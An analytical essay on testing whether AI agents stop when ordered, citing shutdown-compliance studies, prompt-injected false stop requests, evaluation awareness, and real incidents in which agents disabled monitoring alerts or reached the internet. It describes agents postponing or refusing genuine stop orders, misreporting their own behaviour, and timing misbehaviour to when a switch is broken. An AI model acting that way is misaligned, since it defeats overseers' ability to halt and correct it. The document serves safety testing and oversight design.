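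None of the nine tests was about obeying stop orders, and Blandfort and Pawar cite other work in which models' stated preferences did predict their behaviour in particular settings. They also couldn't fully separate models' ignorance of their own behaviour from deliberate misreporting. But a company that wants to rely on a model's promise to stop needs some reason to think it is more accurate than the predictions in these tests.

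Having a second model assess the promise may not help. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about habits typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests. The answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the ratings that 151 people gave to samples of the models' behaviour. Models were better at reporting how wordy they are (0.40). On responsiveness, their answers matched AI judges' ratings (0.53) much more closely than people's (0.18). If the freight company asks another model about its agent's promise, a yes may only show that the two models share assumptions.

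### How agents responded to 63,000 stop requests

A record of what agents do when asked to stop is better evidence than a promise that they will. *ShutdownMod* provides the largest such record so far for agents interrupted during ordinary software work. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at a random point, added a request to stop and asked a model to continue. They tested seven models on 50 tasks in each of three settings, with six versions of the request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

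Two of the settings were benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (working at a command line). The third, SWE-chat, used recordings of developers working with a coding agent. The requests ranged from a plain "Stop now, please" to a notice that the agent had used 95% of its budget.

An agent has good reason to check who sent a stop request, so the researchers signed each request with a secret key. The agent could ask a separate program to check the signature. The agent could then stop, postpone the stop or refuse. The researchers counted it as non-compliant if it postponed, refused or tried to continue its task.

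Non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat, but it varied widely between models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in every setting. Qwen's rate on SWE-bench was only 0.9%, so a company that had tested it only on SWE-bench would not have seen the much higher rate on Terminal-Bench.

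These rates leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the work, such as empty or garbled ones. An engineer who needs confirmation that her agent has stopped would count those as failures too. With them included, 3.2% of replies on SWE-bench, 9.7% on Terminal-Bench and 3.3% on SWE-chat failed to confirm that the agent had stopped.

Some agents checked the signature, found that the request was genuine and still didn't stop. This happened in about 0.8% of SWE-chat tests and accounted for 61% of the non-compliance there. In one case, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown but postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted its finished work.

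Not all of this was resistance. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies that the researchers could classify, the agent agreed to stop without asking for a delay, but chose the command for postponing. It may have misunderstood the command. Either way, a stop that depends on the agent choosing the right command fails when it chooses the wrong one.

On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the agents' non-compliant replies called the request suspicious and 22% put the task first. On SWE-bench, half gave no reason for not complying. Some agents treated the budget warning as a deadline, as when Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Adding a reason to a stop order may therefore make the order less clear. The agents' explanations are self-reports, and *ShutdownMod* does not claim that they reveal the agents' motives.

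Fable 5 never defied a request in almost 3,000 SWE-chat tests, but its true rate of defiance could still be above zero. If the tests were independent, we could be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than about 0.1%. The tests came from only 50 recorded sessions, though. If the agent's response depended entirely on the session, there would be only 50 independent results, and the 95% upper limit would be almost 6%.

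### A message that agents can ignore and strangers can forge

The researchers had earlier run the two benchmarks without signatures, so the request to stop was ordinary text from an unknown sender. Reported non-compliance was 47.5% without signatures and 11.7% with them for Qwen on Terminal-Bench, and 23% without and 0% with them for Fable 5. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because every reply without a registered stop counted as non-compliant in the unsigned runs. When both sets of runs are scored the same way, failures to stop were roughly twice as common without signatures, at 6.6% compared with 3.2% on SWE-bench and 17.3% compared with 9.7% on Terminal-Bench.

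The researchers also hid a false stop request in data that the agents had to read for their Terminal-Bench tasks. Here the right response was to ignore the request and keep working. The table compares the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Defied a signed request | Stopped for a signed request | Stopped for an unsigned request | Stopped for a false request hidden in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
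| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |

Google's Gemini stopped for almost every unsigned request but also for 26 of the 32 false ones. Qwen stopped for none of the false requests, but it ignored almost half of the unsigned ones. An agent that can't tell who is giving an order must either accept too many stop requests or refuse too many. At the freight company, a customer could halt the first kind of agent by typing a stop request into the notes on a shipping record, and the engineer might be unable to halt the second.

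Signatures should help with both problems, but *ShutdownMod* shows this only for genuine requests. Every signature that an agent checked was valid, and the false requests appeared only in the runs without signatures. Agents could also skip the check. GPT-5.6 Sol checked fewer than 7% of the signed requests on Terminal-Bench and stopped for nearly all of them, so it might have stopped just as readily for a request with a forged signature. The freight company's authorisation service avoids this weakness because the service, rather than the agent, verifies that the order comes from someone entitled to give it.

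The study's limits also affect how far anyone should rely on the best scores. The researchers let the agents reply to a request but not carry out any further commands, so "stopped" means that an agent gave the right answer, not that a running job ended. An agent that persuaded its operator never to ask it to stop would score perfectly. The agents also pursued only the goals their task gave them, and an agent that had picked up some other goal in training might resist more.

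### Whether clearer instructions are enough

Agents may also disobey a stop order because nobody told them whether it takes priority over the task. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that several leading models sometimes resisted shutdown to finish a simple task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, argued that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the task and to allow shutdown, without being told which took priority.

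Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who work at Google DeepMind, tested this explanation in a similar experiment. When they told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of their runs. All three models still complied when also told that they would be wiped and replaced. They also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

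This is good evidence that the models were not acting mainly from a wish to survive. Schlatter and colleagues also describe the models as trying to complete their task, so the two groups disagree less than it may seem. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and clearer wording didn't stop every model from resisting shutdown in Schlatter and colleagues' own experiments. Thorstad notes that the remaining resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models, and reads most of the other results as evidence against widespread resistance.

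Commenters on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post disagreed about what the success of a clear instruction shows. One argued that the model may still work out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing, but give the instruction more weight, and that the same reasoning could lead to other unwanted actions that no instruction mentions. Another replied that the worst dangers become much easier to avoid if people can set an agent's priorities by writing them down.

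The freight company's engineer needs the agent to stop whether it would carry on out of diligence or a wish to survive, because it would delete just as many records either way. The company should write the clearer instruction, but that works only if the company has foreseen the conflict and the agent still gives the instruction the same weight eight hours into the job.

### When an agent recognises a test

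In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's original version of the experiment, Gemini considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge in a third of the runs where it failed to comply. A model may resist a shutdown it would otherwise have accepted if it interprets the message as part of a puzzle, or comply only because it interprets the message as a test of obedience. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which changing how strongly models registered a test changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. Evaluators therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming that models always behave better in tests.

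An invented example shows how much evidence this can destroy. Suppose the freight company again thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent resists, meaning that it would refuse 30% of the stop orders it believes are real. The agent obeys the stop order in each of 20 tests. If a resisting agent couldn't recognise any of the tests, its chance of passing them all would be only 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. The company should then lower its estimate from 10% to about 0.01%.

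If such an agent recognises nine tests in ten and always obeys in those, it refuses in only 3% of tests overall. It then passes all 20 with a probability of 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so 20 passes should lower the company's suspicion only to 5.7%.

Testers can look for signs that a model has noticed a test, but the absence of such signs is weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model may notice without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models with public weights. In all six, the model's internal activity could be used to tell test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign that the model knew it was being tested, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would give one. The signal may partly reflect the fact that test questions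 look different from ordinary conversation, so it doesn't prove that a model has concluded it is being tested.

Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model because the model's output so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

Researchers can make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute did this when testing whether models would sabotage safety research. The institute closely imitated a real coding tool, and on ordinary tasks the models could barely tell the imitation from real use. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models still found the scenarios with a chance for sabotage more test-like than real work. A preview of Claude Opus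 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of these scenarios when it could reason first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they warn that they might have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it. They add that realistic details may not be enough to disguise a test. Some dangerous situations hardly ever occur in ordinary use, so a model can reasonably suspect a test from the situation alone.

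Stop orders are easier to test realistically because people often interrupt agents for ordinary reasons. In *ShutdownMod*, two other AI models judged how likely each transcript was to come from a test, on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 and 0.98, while those based on developers' recordings scored 0.79. The same judges gave transcripts of real use 0.81, so they scored everything high but rated the developers' recordings no more likely to be tests than real work. This suggests that interrupting recorded work is a better way to test obedience than inventing a dramatic scenario, though it doesn't show what the tested agents themselves noticed.

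### A system that vouches for its own reasoning

A company might hope to avoid these problems by relying on proof instead of observation. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program will behave a certain way whatever input it receives. If an agent could prove that it would always stop when told, nobody would have to trust its word or wonder whether it had recognised a test.

The difficulty is that the company would have to trust the agent's proofs. A theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits how far a system can establish its own reliability. It applies to any consistent set of axioms and rules that includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Call the system *T* and let *P* be any statement. According to Löb's theorem,

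if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* proves *P*.

So *T* can prove the claim "if *T* proves this statement, the statement is true" only for statements it can already prove. If *T* could prove that claim for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P* is true". Assume that *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true". The argument then runs as follows:

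1. If *T* proves *L*, it also proves that it has done so, because it can check its own proof. Combining this with *L* gives a proof of *P*. *T* can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *P*".
2. Together with the assumption, this gives "if *T* proves *L*, then *P* is true".
3. That is what *L* states, so *T* has proved *L*.
4. *T* can check that it has proved *L*, so by step 2 it proves *P*.

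This becomes a practical difficulty when an agent builds or modifies another agent. Suppose the freight company's agent takes an action only after proving that the action leaves the stop working, and it wants to create a second agent that follows the same rule. The first agent can't check every action the second will take, so it needs to prove that anything the second proves safe is safe. But if both use the same proof system, that system would have to prove that its own proofs can be trusted, which Löb's theorem rules out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

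The first agent could approve a second one that used a weaker system of proof, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the second agent could then approve only a still weaker one, so the systems would get weaker with each new agent. People outside the chain have less of this problem because they can use a stronger system to check each agent, though they still have to accept the axioms of their own system without proof.

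Löb's theorem allows a program to prove particular facts about particular code, even its own. For example, an engineer or an agent could prove that the check in the inference engine returns "no" for every job that the service has marked as stopped. The theorem also concerns proof rather than probability, and a system that reasons in probabilities can have some justified confidence in its later judgements.

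It also has little direct bearing on today's language models, which don't choose actions by proving theorems. Nobody has precisely described what "the agent will stop" means in terms of a model's weights, so there is no statement to prove yet. A model's report that it has checked itself and found no problem is another promise, and the calculation at the start applies to it.

### Tools that pass on a hidden fault

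A company could have the agent check its own code rather than its reasoning. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the weakness of such checks in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, the program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run.

Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a back door whenever it translates the program that checks passwords. People use each version of a compiler to translate the next, and Thompson's compiler detects when it is translating a compiler and adds the same trick to the new version. Its author can then delete the trick from the source code, where a reader could have found it, and compilers made from the clean code will still add the back door.

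Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they didn't write entirely themselves, because reading a program's source code won't reveal a fault introduced by the tools that built it. This weakens one of the main arguments for an external stop, that an engineer can read the switch's code. The engineer also has to trust the compiler, the system that installs updates and the program that displays the code. If AI models write and maintain those tools, a check that uses them isn't independent of the models.

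The argument shows that such a fault is possible, not that it is common. Someone, or some process, has to introduce it, and it has to keep recognising the right programs as they change. In 2005, the computer scientist David Wheeler set out a way to look for it using a second compiler from an independent source. The engineer translates the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to translate the same code again. If the suspect compiler is free of the fault and the conditions are controlled, the final version should match it exactly, so a mismatch shows that something is wrong.

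Wheeler's method works because two independent compilers are unlikely to contain the same trick. The method has no exact equivalent for a trained model, because no written code sets out the model's dispositions, and training it again would produce different weights even if nothing were wrong.

### What would make an assurance worth more

An agent's statements are most useful when someone can check them. The engineer could ask what would still be running if she cut off the agent's output now, rather than whether it will stop, and compare the answer with the server's list of running programs. If the agent leaves out a script, she has found a gap in the stop path before she needs to use it. If its answers are right on 50 jobs, she has some reason to use its list when cleaning up after a stop, but not to skip her own search for leftover programs.

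Promises would also be worth more if researchers measured how often non-compliant agents make them. The 95% in the opening example is a guess. *ShutdownMod* proposes testing models trained to have a fault, and researchers could use the same models to measure how often an agent that ignores stop orders still says it will obey them. If the figure were 20%, a promise to obey would lower the company's suspicion from 10% to about 2%. But the figure might not apply to an agent whose fault arose in some other way.

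When a company can't observe its own agent in a particular situation, Blandfort and Pawar suggest using the measured behaviour of a similar model, or asking what capable agents in general would do. Both avoid the flattering bias of asking the agent about itself. The best evidence of whether an agent will stop when told would come from stopping it at random during real work, through the same channel and with the same wording as a genuine order, so that nothing distinguishes the test from an ordinary interruption. If the stops were independent, 300 without a failure would suggest a failure rate below about 1%.

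Most of those stops would happen while the agent was working properly, but the company needs it to obey when it isn't. To test that, the company could give the agent a copy of the database and a wrong list of the records it has already moved. When the agent starts deleting the wrong records, the engineer tells it to stop and sees whether it obeys her or keeps following the list.

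## What it takes to test a shutdown mechanism

Telling the freight company's agent to stop while it works from a wrong list tests whether the agent obeys. Testing the switch means ordering the authorisation service to refuse the agent's requests. If the switch is broken, nobody will notice as long as the agent keeps obeying.

A test of obedience samples an agent's behaviour. Palisade Research's *shutdown resistance*, for example, reports experiments of 200 runs each, with a margin of error. The margin accounts for chance variation between runs, but not for an agent that recognises the test and would behave differently in real work.

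If an agent can't alter an out-of-band stop, its sincerity doesn't affect a test of that stop. Suppose the agent realises that the company is testing the authorisation service in the afternoon, and it intends to resist a real stop at night. The inference engine rejects the job in the afternoon and would do so at night, because no step depends on the agent's cooperation. The afternoon result therefore applies to the night of the database move, provided the service, the engine and the agent's access to them are the same.

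The watchdog on the freight company's own server is different because the agent has administrator's rights there. If the watchdog ends the agent's process in two seconds during a test on Monday, the company knows only that it worked on Monday. The agent could disable it before Thursday, so the company is again relying on the agent's disposition. An agent that recognised Monday's test could leave the watchdog alone until the test was over.

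ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure that its agents weakened and turned off alerts for an internal monitoring system. The company had no satisfying explanation for this behavior. If a monitor is supposed to trigger a shutdown, turning off its alerts disables the shutdown mechanism even though the switch still works.

Before relying on a test of the switch, the company should give a skilled tester the agent's permissions and ask them to try to alter each step of the shutdown process, including the alert. If the tester succeeds, a good test result is valid only until the agent makes a similar change.

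### From the first fault to the restart

A full test starts with a written standard for passing it. The freight company already has one. It can lose at most 12,000 records, because that is how many it could re-enter by hand, and this amounts to one minute of deletions.

The testers use a copy of the database and run as many jobs as the company has on its busiest night, because a service that responds immediately to one job may be much slower when it receives a thousand at once. They also set up things that a shutdown could miss, such as a deletion script that needs no model output, a second agent with its own job number, a clean-up scheduled for four o'clock and an email in an outgoing queue.

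They then cause a fault, such as deleting some uncopied records, and wait for the monitor to detect it and send the stop command. In a separate run, the engineer sends the command herself. The company needs both runs because the two commands may reach the service by different routes.

The testers check whether the stop worked by looking at the point of effect, where the agent's actions change something. For the freight company, this means the database's own log, the mail server and the bank's list of payments. If the service lists the job as stopped at 2:00 but the database logs another deletion at 2:20, the stop failed.

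Next, the testers search for surviving copies and queued actions. If the search finds only three of the four planted items, it will probably miss some real ones too. The testers also have to keep watching until after four o'clock, when the scheduled clean-up would run.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, warns that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions, and that developers who receive alerts still need to handle errors on the requests themselves. The testers should therefore check how the agent program responds to a refusal. Some programs switch to another supplier's model when the first is unavailable, and could then resume the job outside the authorisation service's control. Developers also have to set up OpenAI's alerts separately for each project, so the testers should include a newly created project, where developers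 are most likely to have forgotten to set them up.

Next, the testers disable the authorisation service. If the design is fail-closed, the engines refuse every request once the stored permissions expire. The testers should also freeze the record of stopped jobs while the service continues to reply, because an engine that can detect an outage may still accept out-of-date answers.

The testers time every stage. Suppose they get these results:

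| Stage | Time | Records lost |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong deletion to alert | 40 seconds | 8,000 |
| Alert to stop order | 5 seconds | 1,000 |
| Stop order to last model output | 25 seconds | 5,000 |
| Last model output to last deletion | 80 seconds | 16,000 |
| Total | 150 seconds | 30,000 |

The authorisation service took less than the 35-second maximum that OpenAI gives for its own switch, but the company still lost two and a half times as many records as it can re-enter. Even if the service were instantaneous, the company would have 25,000 records to recover. It would gain more by ending the script sooner than by speeding up the service.

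Finally, the testers release the stop and confirm that nothing resumes until someone restarts the job. They then trip the switch again, because testers sometimes bypass part of a system during a test and forget to reconnect it.

A company can't do all this every week, but it can get some evidence with almost no disruption by using the switch to end jobs that were about to finish anyway. This shows whether the service has a record of each job and whether the engine rejects it, but not how the company would cope with a half-finished move.

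### A training run that didn't stop automatically

OpenAI's report on an incident of 20 September 2026 shows why a test should begin with a fault. A model in a training run had reached an outside chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, an article on a Turkish technology site, gives the times from the report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:50 | The model gets a reply from outside. |
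| 10:02 | The monitoring system raises an alert of the highest priority. |
| 10:05 | A human reviewer acknowledges the alert. |
| 12:34 | Someone stops the run manually. |

NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's statement that the run "did not stop automatically as expected". It continued for more than two and a half hours after the alert.

The monitor raised the alert, and the manual stop worked once someone used it. Each would probably have passed a test on its own. The fault was somewhere between the alert and the automatic stop. Perhaps the alert never produced a stop order, or the order had no effect, or nobody had connected this run to the automatic stop. A test that planted a fault and then checked whether the run ended would have detected the problem in all three cases, even if the testers had suspected none of them.

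But the test would have had to run in the environment where this model was training. According to DonanımHaber, another OpenAI detector, for unusual network activity, didn't cover that environment. The automatic stop could have had a similar gap, so a company with several training environments has to test the whole chain in each one.

The human backup was also slow. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for dismissing alarms had been in place since August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring requirement covered all tool-using reinforcement learning for models above a certain capability. If the rule applied to this run, staff should have paused it by about 10:35, two hours before they did.

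OpenAI said, as quoted by NDTV, that the missing automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The failure of the automatic stop made people less sure that they should use the manual one, so the two stops were less independent than they looked. The freight company could test for this with a drill in which testers disable the automatic stop, cause a fault on the copied database without warning the engineer on duty, and time how long she takes to act.

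OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after the incident. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, quotes OpenAI as saying it would not resume until it had confirmed the repair of the gap in its network restrictions and done more red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a system's protections. That condition doesn't mention the automatic stop, but DonanımHaber reports that OpenAI has also begun testing the steps that follow an alert. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a fresh run instead of using the model from the September run.

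OpenAI announced Control Room seven weeks after the incident. Its 35-second limit starts only when a stop order arrives. If the monitor sent no stop order on 20 September, a faster switch would have made no difference.

### What 300 successful trials show

Suppose the freight company trips its switch 300 times and it works every time. If the switch really failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be

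0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

A higher failure rate would make this result even less likely, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this limit. One failure in the 300 trials would raise it to about 1.6%.

Showing that a failure rate is very low takes many trials. US rules required a rocket's flight termination system to have a failure rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that.

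The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the occasions when the company will need the switch. Suppose the company runs agents in 20 environments but has connected the switch in only 19. If the testers run all 300 trials in one randomly chosen environment, they have a 95% chance of missing the fault. Running one trial in each environment would find it with only 20 trials.

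### Faults that appear between tests

Even 300 successful trials are evidence only about the switch as it was when tested. A software update the next day could disable it, and nobody would notice because the switch is normally idle. Engineers look for such hidden faults with proof tests, which are periodic trials of a safety device.

Suppose hidden faults disable the switch 0.2 times a year, or once every five years on average. Each proof test finds any fault, and the company repairs it immediately. A fault can arise at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval. The chance that the switch is dead at a random moment is then approximately

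fault rate × interval ÷ 2.

With yearly tests, the risk is 0.2 × 1 ÷ 2 = 10%. With monthly tests, it is 0.2 × (1/12) ÷ 2, or about 0.8%. This approximation is slightly too high when tests are rare, and the exact figure for yearly tests is 9.4%.

A monthly test that checks only part of the stop path is much less useful. Suppose it confirms that the service records stop orders but not that the engines refuse output, and so detects only half of the faults. The other half remain until a full test once a year. The switch is then dead

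0.1 × (1/12) ÷ 2 + 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 ≈ 5.4%

of the time, which is more than six times as much as with full monthly tests.

Tests can also cause faults. If testers forget to remove a bypass after one test in 200, and the bypass disables the switch until the next test, the switch is disabled for an extra 0.5% of the time, however often the company tests. Tripping the switch again at the end of each test removes most of that risk.

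The company also has to estimate how often the switch develops faults. If the company has found none in five years, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.6 a year. At that rate, the switch could still be out of order up to 2.5% of the time with monthly tests. Updates are a likely cause of faults, so the company should test after each change to the stop path as well as on a fixed schedule.

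### An opponent who chooses the moment

Both calculations assume that whether the switch is working is unrelated to when the company needs it. That is reasonable for accidents, such as an agent misreading its list. But an agent trying to avoid being stopped could choose to misbehave when the switch isn't working.

With monthly tests, the switch still breaks about once every five years and stays broken for about two weeks, which averages 0.8% of the time. An agent that could tell when the switch was broken would wait until then to act, so the switch would fail every time the company needed it. More frequent tests shorten each fault but don't make faults less frequent. Even with daily tests, a fault lasts 12 hours on average, long enough for an agent that acts every two seconds to take 21,600 actions.

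An agent that knew only the dates of the tests would gain less. Just before a yearly test, the chance that the switch is dead is about 18%, nearly double the average. The company can remove this advantage by keeping the dates from the agent.

An agent could defeat a shutdown switch by choosing the situation as well as by choosing the moment. A switch that fails in one situation out of 200 has a 22% chance of passing 300 random trials. An agent that discovered that situation and could bring it about could defeat the switch at any time.

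The company therefore also needs testers who search for weaknesses instead of sampling ordinary conditions. If they find none, the switch has withstood those testers, with the tools and time they had. Nobody can calculate from that how often the switch would fail against a more capable agent, so it helps if the switch is small enough for people to analyse completely, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

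A fail-closed design also helps, because a fault the engine can detect stops the agent instead of letting it run unchecked. Proof tests then have to find only the faults the engine can't detect.

### Results that outsiders could check

Outsiders can't easily assess a laboratory's claim that its switch works unless they see the test results. The table lists results that would let them judge the claim.

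| What the laboratory would publish | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|
| The number of trials and failures, with the load and the models involved | An upper limit on the failure rate in those conditions |
| The number of environments it tested, out of the total | How much of its computing the results cover |
| The dates of proof tests and the faults they found | How much of the time the switch is likely to be dead |
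| The longest time for each stage, from first fault to last effect | How much an agent could do before it stopped |
| What happened when testers disabled the control service | Whether the switch fails closed |
| The testers' access, tools and time, and who employed them | How hard anyone had tried to defeat the switch |
| The number of real stops, including false ones | Whether staff use the switch, and how much work it interrupts |

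Publishing a description of an unrepaired gap in a shutdown mechanism would help an attacker, so a laboratory could reasonably wait until it had fixed the gap. Counts of trials and stop times reveal much less, and the laboratory could give more detailed records to an independent examiner.

OpenAI publishes a small part of this. It has given a maximum time for one stage, and its September report includes the times for a real failure. But its announcement of Control Room included no independent results or counts of real stops, as CIOL noted.

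The September failure became public through a different kind of disclosure. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published four days before the incident, sets out how the company will report unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* explains that researchers take incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. Because the framework is about models that misbehave, engineers who found during a routine test that a shutdown switch didn't work, with no misbehaving model involved, might have nothing to report under it.

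Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents, months after they happened, according to The Indian Express. Such reports can show that a safeguard failed, but they can't give a failure rate, because they leave out the times it worked. OpenAI points out that the industry has no common standard even for disclosing misalignment.

The outside assessors at OpenAI could fill some of the gap. According to thezvi's list, Apollo Research is examining four claims about whether models work against their developers and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. None of the four is about whether a stop order works. But assessors are being offered access to source code and monitoring systems, so they could later plant a harmless fault in a training run and check whether the run stops.

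## Who may order a stop, and who must obey

A stop mechanism can pass every test and still fail because nobody uses it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Any rider could have pressed the marked stop button without asking permission, but Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

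At an AI company, the person who notices a problem may need permission to stop the system, and stopping it costs the company money. So even a switch that no AI agent can reach may depend on people who have reasons not to use it.

### When the developer holds the switch

If a regulator suspects that a developer is putting income before safety, the regulator has to treat the developer's decision to continue as part of the process that needs stopping. The developer's stop switch is also part of that process, because the developer runs every step of the stop path and can change any of them.

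Suppose an alarm about a popular model has a 5% chance of being real, a real fault would cause $100 million of damage, and withdrawing the model for a day costs the developer $2 million. The expected damage is $5 million, so the developer should withdraw the model. But if the developer expects to pay for only a fifth of any damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, leaving the model running costs it $1 million on average, which is $1 million less than withdrawing it.

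One remedy is to make the developer pay for more of the damage. In this example, the developer would stop the model if it expected to pay for more than 40% of the damage. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. Liability works less well when victims can't trace the harm to a developer, or when the damage is greater than the developer could pay.

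Developers sometimes accept large costs. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't bill customers for the extra computing. But this followed a public breach, so it is weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to a private alarm while a competitor was catching up.

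### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

A developer can also limit its own discretion in advance. OpenAI, for example, requires staff to pause a run unless they can dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the monitoring can take up to 30 minutes to raise the alarm. A run could therefore continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble even if everyone follows the rule. TechSpot reports that the monitoring covers tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use by the stronger Astra model.

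Under OpenAI's rule, whoever wants a run to continue has to show that nothing is wrong, whereas the burden of proof is ordinarily on whoever wants to pause it. This changes the outcome only for alerts that staff can't resolve in time, but there may be many such alerts.

Suppose that 5 of 100 alerts are real. Within half an hour, staff confirm two of the real ones and correctly dismiss 57 of the 95 false ones, which leaves 41 unresolved. If a pause required proof of danger, the three real problems among the 41 would continue. OpenAI's rule requires a pause in all 41 cases, which stops the three real problems but also causes 38 unnecessary pauses. That is worthwhile if letting a real problem continue does more than about 13 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause.

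The rule changes the burden of proof, but OpenAI's staff still decide whether the evidence is good enough to dismiss an alarm. A team that has paused 38 runs for nothing may start to accept weaker evidence. To guard against this, the company could record the reason for every dismissal and have an outsider review a sample. It would also need someone to enforce the rule, since the training run of 20 September continued for two and a half hours after its alert.

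### Who else could give the order

| Who orders the stop | What they can stop | Why they might get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, such as the freight company | Its own agents | It needs the work finished. |
| The developer | Every use of the model on computers it controls | It loses income and may fall behind competitors. |
| An independent body | Whatever a contract or law allows | It may depend on the developer for fees and access. |
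| The state | Systems run by companies it can compel | It may learn of the problem late, or act for political reasons. |

The operator is usually closest to the problem but can shut down the least. The commentator Goryachev tells companies running an agent on someone else's model that their shutdown authority "ends at your own integration". The freight company can revoke its agent's credentials, but if the model itself is faulty, other customers' agents will keep running on it.

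An outside body must be independent enough to displease the company it inspects. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. That pressure would presumably be stronger if auditors could also order a shutdown. CalMatters reports that a panel advising California's governor suggested having state officials assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. A proposed ballot measure, described in the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*, would go further by creating a state commission that could issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm. Registration fees and annual assessments would support the commission's work.

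A state has the most power to compel a developer but often doesn't know what is happening inside the company. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems under the EU's rules. The company has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Legal uncertainty about what companies must report may be part of the reason. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use models internally.

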